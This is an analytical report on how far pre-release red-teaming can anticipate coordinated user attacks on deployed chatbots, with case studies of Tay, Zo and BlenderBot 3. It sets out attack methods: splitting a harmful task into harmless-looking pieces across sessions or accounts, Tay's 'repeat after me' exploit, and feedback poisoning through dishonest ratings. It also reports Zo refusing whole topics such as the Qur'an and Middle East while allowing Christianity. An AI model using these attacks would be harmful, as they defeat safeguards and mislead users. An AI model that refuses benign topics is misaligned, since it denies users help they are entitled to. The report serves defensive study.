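# Limits of pre-release red-teaming against coordinated users of deployed AI systems

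## What testing before release can cover, and what users bring afterwards

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its maker's consent, to find failures before hostile users do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and the National Security Agency applied the method to classified computer systems in the 1980s. AI red-teaming reached a wider public within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest such exercise up to then. AI red teams today mostly try to make a model produce something its maker has forbidden, such as working attack code or instructions for a weapon.

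Much red-teaming happens in a test window, the limited period before release when red-teamers have access to the system. After release, anyone with an account can attack the system for as long as it runs, and attackers can talk to each other. Some form coordinated campaigns, in which many people, or one actor with many accounts, pursue a shared aim against a system and pass on what works. The question is how much a short test by a few people can reveal about a system that will then face such campaigns.

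### Who tests, and with what access

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of evaluations of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in-house, according to their *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models. OpenAI said in *Early access for safety testing* that its outside testers included a standing Red Teaming Network, independent testing organisations, and the American and British government AI safety institutes. Companies also hire contractors, and some run bounties, which pay members of the public for attacks that work. Developers increasingly use language models as attackers too. Anthropic's automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the target per task and can rewind the conversation when a safeguard blocks it.

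*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for testers. With black-box access, a tester sends messages and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. With grey-box access, the tester can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and train it further on their own data. White-box access covers the whole system, including the safeguards. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

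A black-box tester may receive a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse and does not give to customers. Testing this version shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, while attacking the version with safeguards measures how well they work.

### What counts as a finding

A jailbreak is a way of prompting or otherwise operating a model that gets past its safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak works for one task or a few, and the attacker has to rework it for others. A universal jailbreak works for most or all of the tasks the safeguards are meant to block. It is more serious because the attacker can use it across those tasks without reworking it each time.

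Many of the safeguards under attack are safety classifiers, separate models that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. In Fable 5, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic on hacking and passes anything suspicious to a second language model that helps decide whether to block it. Classifiers also wrongly flag some harmless requests or conversations, and the share they flag is called the false positive rate. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt ten thousand of them, so a developer cannot keep raising the sensitivity until the red team's attacks stop working.

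Deciding whether a result is a jailbreak, and how serious it is, takes judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released that September, bases the grading on four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last depends on what other people do with the technique, which testers can estimate but not observe.

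In a borderline case from the same card, Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged one to be permitted repair work. In the other ten, the red-teamers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and had never shown the model the target or the overall aim. Four of the ten ended in a working exploit, each time with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic concluded that weaker models could probably do the same on their own, and recorded no universal jailbreak.

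That seems a fair measure of what Fable 5.1 added. But an attacker has no reason to care which model wrote which part, and the method closely resembles a distributed attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and sends them through separate sessions or accounts.

The company then uses the findings to decide whether and how to release the model, with input from outside testers. Usually it fixes the problems and tests again, as when OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A company can also release separate versions, as Anthropic did when it gave the public Fable 5, which has safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic decided against a general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the jump in its capabilities.

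### How long the test windows are

Developers disclose test windows inconsistently, and for many models they don't disclose them at all. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures. miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results. The table gives the 2025 and 2026 entries that concern independent testers. METR is a research organisation that measures what models can do on their own, SecureBio works on biological risks, and AISI and CAISI are the British and American government institutes.

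| Model and release | Tester | Time | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks | OpenAI gave the first figure, METR the second |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access from 7 days before release | Anthropic |
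| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI |

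The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5's evaluation period comes near that. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack time to design new methods, build their own tools or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

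METR and SecureBio were measuring what the models can do rather than attacking their safeguards, so the time outsiders spent on red-teaming is even less well documented. A company's own staff may also have had the model for much longer than outside testers. Individual red-teamers can have very little time. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) surveys instructions that gave human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks.

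Outside testers' access to models before release has not clearly improved during 2026. Testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said they now got days instead of weeks, often through a single connection that they shared with other testers and that had a usage cap. The UK institute called its June window for testing Fable 5 "compressed". In September, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Yet Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Access is voluntary, and former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on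 the companies' good side.

### The case for testing first, and its critics

The best argument for testing before release is that some decisions can only be made then. A company can withhold a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or retrain it before any customer depends on its behaviour. Once a user has working instructions for making a weapon, the company cannot take them back by patching the model, and once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

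Red-teamers also have advantages that attackers lack. They can switch off the filters, query the helpful-only version of the model and, with white-box access, look for dangerous abilities that would never show up in ordinary conversation, so an hour of their time can reveal more than an hour of an outsider's. The practitioner's essay *Red-teaming* claims more modestly that the work turns some "unknown unknowns" into known ones, which shows a developer where to put safeguards.

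Critics object to what people infer from testing, but few want less of it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with academics, officials and company staff in December 2024, and concluded that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does. The public tends to hear "we red-teamed this model" as an assurance. CSET prefers to treat a result as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

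The workshop also found that most exercises attack one model in isolation, although many of the harms people fear arise from the larger product or from what someone does with an answer. Participants wanted companies to publish more about how they test, but thought companies had little incentive to do so. CSET proposed, among other remedies, testing a guarded and an unguarded version side by side, and releasing a model to a small group first so that red-teamers can learn how real users behave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) goes further and argues for opening red-teaming to the public.

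Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have misunderstood red-teaming. They argue that a red team should question a plan from its conception, including whether to build the system at all, whereas companies bring testers in to attack something already built. Interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) support this. Practitioners described red-teaming as "the last pass", which typically comes after development is complete, when any finding may force a costly revision. One team found a way to pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

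This weakens the argument that faults are easier to fix before release, but does not defeat it. A fault found in the final week is still easier to fix than the same fault found after release, but by then the developer is under pressure to meet a launch date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also objects to testing only the final version, mainly because a model can do damage inside the company before release.

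Majumdar and colleagues add that real users often behave differently than developers assumed, so testing has to continue after launch. This includes deployment monitoring, which means watching a released system's traffic for misuse and failures.

### What public release adds

Several separate pressures begin at launch, and a test window reproduces some of them much better than others.

- The number of attempts rises. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 about 6,500 requests in all, and a service with a million daily users who each send ten messages receives as many in about a minute.
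- Time keeps passing. A technique that someone invents five months after launch could not have appeared in any test window.
- Attackers become more varied. Most testing is in English, for instance, and a user may try a language that nobody on the red team speaks.
- People share what works. One user posts a successful wording in a forum, and by evening thousands who could never have found it are pasting it in.
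- They adapt to repairs. The developer blocks a phrase in the morning, and the forum has a substitute by the afternoon.
- One person can use many accounts. Twenty accounts each ask for one innocent-looking piece of a task. Catching this takes stateful monitoring, which remembers earlier sessions and accounts and judges related requests together.
- Some attackers have stronger motives. A fraudster who lives off the output will carry on long after a contractor's paid hours have run out.
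- The product changes after the test. Anthropic had altered one of Fable 5's safeguards by two days after the date of its system card.

Developers can pay for some of what users bring after release. Automated attackers supply more attempts, bounties bring in outside testers, and a longer testing period gives slower methods a chance. annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory minimum of 10 days of testing, possibly rising to 90, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, though mainly to delay a company's own use of a new model.

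Sharing among users is harder to imitate in testing. Red-teamers usually work under confidentiality, and *Red-teaming* says that they solve the same problems separately because they share so little with each other. The public isn't bound by confidentiality. Tests therefore tend to measure how well individuals or small teams do from scratch, while a released system has to withstand whatever its most successful users have shared with the rest.

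### Two ways a crowd can succeed

In the simpler case, the system stays the same and users together learn how to use it. Every jailbreak they find was already present when the red team tested the model, and more searching might have found it. The harmful output goes first to the person who asked for it, and the developer can respond by blocking the method or retraining the model.

In the other case, the crowd changes the system. This requires a learning channel, meaning any way that users' messages or ratings change how a system later answers other people. A campaign can exploit a learning channel through feedback poisoning, in which its members give dishonest ratings or messages so that a system trained on them learns something harmful or false. The system then gives bad answers to people who took no part in the campaign.

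A red team that attacks a frozen copy cannot find a failure the system learns from users after release, however long it has, because the behaviour does not exist yet. It would have to attack the learning process by acting as a hostile crowd over many rounds of updates and checking how the system changed. Blocking one bad answer does not remove what the system learned, so the developer has to close the channel it learned through, remove the poisoned data or go back to an earlier version. The usual example of this kind of failure is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016.

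## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later, after users got it to post racist and misogynistic messages. Its developers, from Microsoft's research arm and its search engine Bing, gave it the voice of a teenage girl and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. There is good evidence that users abused Tay, but much less that it learned anything from them. The popular account, in which Tay learned hatred from its users, would make it an early case of feedback poisoning.

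### From launch to shutdown

Tay went live on a Wednesday morning. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter the more people talked to it. Professional comedians had also written material for it, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

The first thread about Tay on 4chan's /pol/ board opened at 11:00. 4chan is a message board where anyone can post anonymously, and many regulars on /pol/, its politics section, enjoy provoking people with mainstream views. For nearly six hours they sent Tay whatever they thought might set it off, apparently without any idea of how it worked, and mostly got some laughs out of the replies. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone put instructions on /pol/, with an example to prove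 that it worked. (These times have no reliable time zone, so the gaps between them matter more than the hours.)

Tay's account praised Hitler, called for genocide and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. Just past midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep and stopped tweeting. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) counted more than 96,000 tweets, which is about 100 a minute over 16 hours.

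Microsoft's staff spent hours deleting Tay's worst tweets. This limited the harm but also removed most of the evidence, and Gizmodo pointed out that some of the surviving screenshots could be fakes. A week later, the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it down again and never brought it back.

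### What Microsoft had tested

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research arm, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he said, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

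Lee did not say what the oversight was, but he probably meant the repeat command, since he wrote of "a vulnerability" in the singular. The stated aim of the stress tests may matter more. Testing whether people enjoy talking to a bot requires testers who are willing to be entertained, and they have little reason to try to make it say something vile.

Some of the filtering worked. Tay gave safe stock answers on certain subjects, such as the 2014 killing of Eric Garner by New York police, so Microsoft's staff had evidently thought about which topics could embarrass the company. But the filters covered little or none of the text that came in through the repeat command. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar told Business Insider, in remarks that Fortune (2016) reprinted, that Microsoft could easily have banned certain words or limited the kinds of answer Tay could give. A check on every finished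 tweet, whatever had produced it, would have stopped the slurs but been less effective against offensive sentences made of ordinary words.

Azhar also suggested that staff could have approved Tay's messages by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed Tay down. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds to read each one, this would have taken about 17 people working at once. Microsoft could have afforded them, or it could have limited how often Tay tweeted.

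### The precedent in China

Microsoft's confidence came partly from XiaoIce, a chatbot it had launched in China in 2014. Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using it, but Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that it chatted with only 15 million of its 40 million Weibo followers. By either count, XiaoIce's release was a far larger trial than any red team could run, and it had gone on for more than a year, apparently without a serious incident.

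XiaoIce's trial involved different users, though. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes the journalist Peter Bright, who suggested that Chinese censorship "may well protect the bot". Nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre, he wrote, because the messages would disappear, and users who feared for their accounts would hold back. Vanian made a similar argument about the language XiaoIce had learned from. Both were guessing, as Bright admitted. People also seem to have used XiaoIce differently, often turning to it when they were heartbroken or had lost a job.

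Microsoft was also filtering XiaoIce, and confirmed in November 2016 that the bot avoided certain topics (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). So XiaoIce's good record was at best weak evidence of how a bot would fare on Twitter. Lee's post described America as a "radically different cultural environment", and Microsoft built Tay to find out whether a similar bot would succeed there. The company knew the audience would differ, but seems to have thought mainly about whether Americans would like the bot.

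### What Tay repeated and what it made up

That week, The Verge found that many of Tay's nastiest tweets had come from users who told it to repeat them, and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) came to a similar view. Copying of this kind involves no learning. Users supplied the offensive text, and Tay only published it from a Microsoft account.

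Tay composed other tweets itself. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said the Holocaust was made up. It called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero and a beautiful woman in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes a launch-day exchange in which the magazine's reporter teased Tay for failing to choose between two pop singers and got back a crude remark about rape.

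These tweets show that Tay could be offensive without being told to repeat anything, but not that the attackers had taught it to be. A system that assembles sentences from public text can link Hitler to atheism without any influence from 4chan users, particularly if the text was already offensive. MIT Technology Review blamed the training data, which it described as "a bunch of nasty tweets", but gave no source. The Jenner tweets look like the output of a program that draws on whatever text is nearest, without keeping to a consistent position.

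The case that Tay used what it learned from some users in its replies to others rests largely on how Microsoft had advertised it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, quoted a Tay developer who had told BuzzFeed that the more you talk to Tay, "the smarter she gets in terms of how she can speak to you". Walker concluded that Tay drew on racist messages when it replied to other people. But the developer's words also fit a bot that adapts to each user separately, and Fortune reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Such a bot would be foul to users who were foul to it, but it would have no learning channel, because one user's messages would never change what another user received.

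Lee wrote that Microsoft expected the AI to improve through more interaction, but he did not say how often it would update. If engineers planned to collect conversations for weeks before retraining Tay, the attackers could not have taught it anything by midnight.

Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, was the only subject on which reporters noticed a sustained attempt to teach Tay. Tay told one user who wanted its support "i think i do", which may have been just an agreeable reply. Later it sent nearly identical tweets condemning Gamergate. The Washington Post took these as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in, and they do look more like a stock answer than a learned one.

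Microsoft's explanations put less emphasis on learning over time. One statement on 24 March said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Another that day blamed users for abusing its "commenting skills", and Lee's post on 25 March blamed the attack on a vulnerability. Outsiders cannot determine whether Tay learned its responses from the attackers, but Microsoft could have tested this by putting the Gervais question to a copy of Tay saved before launch. If the copy gave the same answer, the attackers had not taught Tay that answer. Quartz wrote at the time, in *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, that it was unclear how much Tay had learned, and that still seems right.

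### How the stronger version spread

Later accounts left out this doubt. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) stated that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, and gave the Gervais tweet as its example.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, gives the same account in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that security teams use to plan their defences. Its entry, "Tay Poisoning", breaks the attack into four steps: attackers reached Tay through Twitter, Tay used its conversations there as training data, the attackers skewed that data by having Tay repeat abusive language, and as a result Tay began to direct such language at innocent users.

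An early version of the entry, on the *Case Studies Page* of the catalogue's forerunner, cited two sources, Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article. Lee never claims in the post that the attackers changed what Tay learned, so the claim seems to come from the article and, through it, from a tweet with several possible explanations. The current entry adds links to two incident databases and lists Microsoft as the reporter, so the company may have confirmed the account from inside knowledge. However, the entry contains no logs or comparisons that would let a reader check.

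A defender who believes the entry will look first at the training data. But if the repeat command produced most of Tay's offensive tweets, removing that command would have prevented most of them, whereas cleaning the data would not have. Later chatbots whose makers openly train them on user feedback are better evidence of what a crowd can teach a system.

### Whether the attack was coordinated

Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" from the start, in a 24 March statement that appears in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. Lee repeated the charge the next day. Walker didn't believe it. He allowed that some posters might have been working together, but thought outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous behaviour for a conspiracy. He quoted a Twitter user who said people don't need to coordinate to post silly things at a chatbot.

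The essay from Santa Clara University criticized many news stories for the opposite mistake, treating Tay as a mirror of online conversation in general and ignoring the group that had deliberately corrupted it. MITRE's account of who was responsible has changed from "average users of Twitter" who had coordinated, in the early version, to 4chan users in the current one.

The timeline partly supports both sides. Until late afternoon the attack looks as Walker described it, with many people independently trying to provoke a bot. Then one person posted a method that worked, and others started using it. Nobody seems to have given orders or divided up the work, so "coordinated attack" makes it sound more organised than it was. But the users had a shared aim and passed on what worked, which is enough for a coordinated campaign as this report uses the term. Coordination also can't explain everything,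 since the MIT Technology Review reporter wasn't part of any campaign.

Walker's version is more worrying for anyone planning a test. Most products might never face an organised attack, but if a crowd will form by itself within hours of a launch, for fun and at no cost, developers have to treat it as a normal condition of releasing a public bot.

### What a longer test would have found

The repeat command was an easy fault to find, because it took only one message in plain English and no knowledge of how Tay worked. A hostile tester might well have found it in an afternoon. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since a tester can try thousands of things and only one of them turned out to matter. Still, the scripts for ALICE, a well-known older chatbot, already included a "repeat after me" command, so the idea was not new in 2016.

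With more weeks of the same user studies, testers would probably still have missed that Tay could repeat what users typed, or noticed it and dismissed it. Such repetition is harmless in a laboratory, where only the person who typed the words sees the result. On Twitter, the words appeared under Microsoft's name to more than 50,000 followers, and users could aim them at a real person. Testers had to consider the bot and the platform together to see the danger, and CSET's workshop found that most red-teaming exercises leave out this step. Quinn said that night that designers who weren't asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed.

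The crowd supplied speed and publicity that a small team could not have reproduced. Instructions were published five minutes after the discovery. After that, anyone who read /pol/ could use the command without having to discover it, and each screenshot advertised the bot to more people who might want to try. Testers could have estimated this effect in advance, without a real crowd, by assuming that every user would know any trick one user had found.

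Tay is weaker evidence about the other pressures of public release. Hardly anyone had time to adapt to Microsoft's repairs before the company took the bot offline, and the fault did not take months to appear or depend on one person using many accounts. If Tay did learn from its users within the day, no test of a frozen copy would have caught that part of the failure.

Lee concluded more broadly that Microsoft "cannot fully predict all possible human interactive misuses without learning from mistakes". The general claim is hard to dispute, but the repeat command is a poor example of it because a company could have predicted that misuse.

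### Zo

Microsoft released a successor to Tay, Zo, in December 2016, and launched it much more carefully. In October, David Forstrom, Microsoft's director of conversational computing, had told VentureBeat that Tay was "a learning experience for us". PYMNTS reported that Zo had already talked to 100,000 people in a quiet trial and that Microsoft had added "strong checks and balances" against exploitation. Zo started on the messaging app Kik and was not available on Twitter at first. A bad reply in a private chat reaches one person unless that person shares it, so the choice of platform reduced the publicity even if Zo behaved no better than Tay.

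The other change was that Zo refused to discuss whole subjects. When Bloomberg asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo answered that politics was "something you're not supposed to casually discuss" (*Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*). It would not talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter either. IEEE Spectrum reported that Zo could leave the conversation with "im better than u bye" if a user kept pressing.

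This made Zo a worse companion. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016) found that even a casual mention of Donald Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan led to a refusal. Zo also turned away any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether friendly or hostile, but would discuss Christianity. These false positives affected users unequally, because Zo rebuffed Muslim and Jewish teenagers who brought up their religion but not Christian ones.

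The refusals did not always work, either. Shah's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* describes how BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" in a 2017 conversation about healthcare. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects in the user's messages would have found nothing to block, because it was Zo that brought up the Qur'an.

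## Chatbots that learn from user feedback: BlenderBot 3, a poisoning experiment and GPT-4o

It is uncertain whether Tay learned anything from its users, but the makers of some later chatbots said that they trained them on users' conversations or ratings. Meta did this with BlenderBot 3 in 2022, and OpenAI did it with GPT-4o in 2025. Neither case involved a successful poisoning campaign, so the evidence that one could work comes mainly from experiments.

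### How ratings and conversations become training data

A developer first trains a language model to predict a large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of good example answers. The developer then trains it on preferences, usually through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the developer scores them on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public can be one of these signals.

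Most users never rate a chatbot's answers, so many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any answer. It can label the millions of answers that nobody rated. The developer trains the chatbot on those labels, releases the new version and collects more ratings. Dishonest ratings can distort the reward model's predictions and cause it to mislabel answers that no dishonest user saw.

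A dishonest user can interfere with this process at several points. Some developers train a chatbot to imitate the human side of its conversations, so it can learn to copy abusive messages. A user can also steer the chatbot into saying something it would rarely say unprompted, which adds that answer to the training data, and then rate it up or rate a good answer down. Users normally cannot write the chatbot's answers themselves, and developers have tended to treat this as a safeguard.

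### BlenderBot 3's public demo

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public web page. The chatbot could search the internet and store facts about the person it was talking to. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta wanted the public to use the chatbot, not only paid workers, because paid workers mostly talk about what researchers tell them to, so their conversations are a poor guide to what people want.

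Each BlenderBot 3 reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude", after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. A safety classifier and a list of forbidden words screened both the user's messages and the bot's, and the bot changed the subject if they flagged anything. Users also had to promise not to provoke it into making offensive statements, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

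Meta planned to retrain BlenderBot 3 in large batches rather than update it during conversations. A crowd could therefore embarrass the company over a weekend but could not change the model that quickly, and staff had months to examine the data the crowd had produced.

BlenderBot 3 embarrassed Meta at once. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that the bot had repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also claimed to be a plumber and called Meta's chief executive "too creepy and manipulative". Meta left the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, wrote on 8 August that it had already collected 70,000 conversations and that users had flagged only 0.11 per cent of replies as inappropriate. Meyer observed that Microsoft had taken Tay offline for such output, whereas companies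 now treated it as necessary for training, which he thought was fair enough.

The 0.11 per cent looked reassuring mainly because few users report inappropriate replies. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later paid crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks) to judge a sample of replies. The crowdworkers rated 1.1 per cent as inappropriate. At that rate, about 30,000 of the 2.8 million replies the researchers analysed would be inappropriate, but users had flagged only 2,272.

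### Telling helpful users from trolls

Meta's researchers expected some users to be malicious, and studied in advance how a model could learn from the others. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a test from messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled as safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and made half the users trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. They then trained a classifier on 200 labelled messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Guessing would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time.

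To estimate how far to trust a single label, the researchers split the training data into parts, trained a model on all the parts but one, and had it predict the labels in the part it had not seen. Their trust score for a message x is

f(x) = yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the user called the message unsafe and 0 if the user called it safe, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that it is unsafe. The score is simply the probability that the model gives to the user's own label. If a user marks a message as safe and the model thinks it 90 per cent likely to be unsafe, the score is 0.1.

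Trolls tend to be repeat offenders, so the researchers also scored users. One method combines the two levels:

score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g

Here g is the average trust score of the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. With α = 0.5, a doubtful label with f = 0.6 gets a combined score of 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove the label in the second case. Another method first drops every user whose labels disagree with the model too often, then removes the remaining users' suspicious labels one at a time.

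The table gives the error rates. The last column covers "gaslight trolls", Ju and colleagues' term for users who send only subtly abusive messages and mark them all as safe.

| Training method | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every label | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
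| Remove suspicious users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the best method came fairly close to perfect removal, although 46 per cent of the data it discarded was good. Removing whole users worked less well, because even trolls label some messages correctly.

Against gaslight trolls, all four filters did worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data contained no subtly abusive messages with correct labels, so the model that checked the labels had no correct examples of this kind to learn from. This is the more worrying result when users coordinate, because people with a shared aim would probably all give the same kind of false label, as the gaslight trolls did, rather than make random mistakes.

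The researchers also tried the combined score on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's real users. It again did better than judging each message alone, but the task was to spot low-quality messages, and nobody checked whether it could spot dishonest ratings. The researchers did not study repeated rounds of training, in which errors might build up, and they gave each simulated troll only one account. A user score has much less evidence against someone who spreads false labels over many accounts or hides them among honest ones.

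### What the live demo produced

Meta's demo eventually collected 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues analysed the 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed 26 per cent as adversarial because the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages in each, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. Crowdworkers judged 2.4 per cent of the bot's replies inappropriate in the adversarial conversations and 0.6 per cent in the rest.

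A small trial had not prepared Meta for these users. Before the launch, the company ran a few advertisements to bring people to the bot, and those visitors were much less hostile and much less interested in divisive politics or in Meta itself. The hostile users arrived with press coverage and social media posts. Even a trial that recruits many strangers can miss the people who come because they have heard that a bot says terrible things.

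Hostile users' ratings were more honest than their messages would suggest. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers rated only 46 per cent of the human messages as good, but they approved of 81 per cent of the replies that these users had liked, compared with 77 per cent of the replies that users had left unrated. The difference is small, but it is in the direction expected if the likes were honest. Rudeness is a poor test of whose ratings to trust, because people can swear at a chatbot without trying to corrupt it, and those who are trying to corrupt it can be polite.

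The filter helped only a little. A reward model built from 94,000 public ratings, split between training and testing, agreed with the crowdworkers 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing the ratings of distrusted users raised this to 82.0 per cent. Training on about 23,000 paid labels instead helped far more, raising agreement to 88.8 per cent. Combining the two sources gave 89.2 per cent, but adding the cleaned public ratings to the paid labels made the model slightly worse at telling safe messages from unsafe ones.

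Xu and colleagues used these methods to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x. In 213 harmless conversations, crowdworkers approved of 94.4 per cent of its replies, against 85.3 per cent for the original, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. So a company can improve a chatbot using feedback from a public that includes many trolls.

In experiments with a much smaller version of BlenderBot 3, training on predicted ratings improved replies in general, but in the most hostile conversations the share that Meta's own updated safety classifier labelled safe fell from 64 to 60 per cent. That share rose above 99 per cent only when the researchers added examples in which the bot responded to an unsafe conversation by politely changing the subject.

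Meta had trained the original version of that classifier on abusive Wikipedia comments and on attacks by crowdworkers. It scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on tests of the same kinds, but 51 on the demo's real conversations. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the classifier had already screened those conversations, so the unsafe replies left in them were ones it had missed. Even so, retraining on labelled conversations from the demo, which Meta could not have had before the release, raised the score to 98.

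### A few hundred dishonest ratings

The trolls who used BlenderBot 3 mostly wanted to be rude. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a more purposeful user could achieve. Their attacker has no special access and can only write prompts and rate the answers, all of which the model generates.

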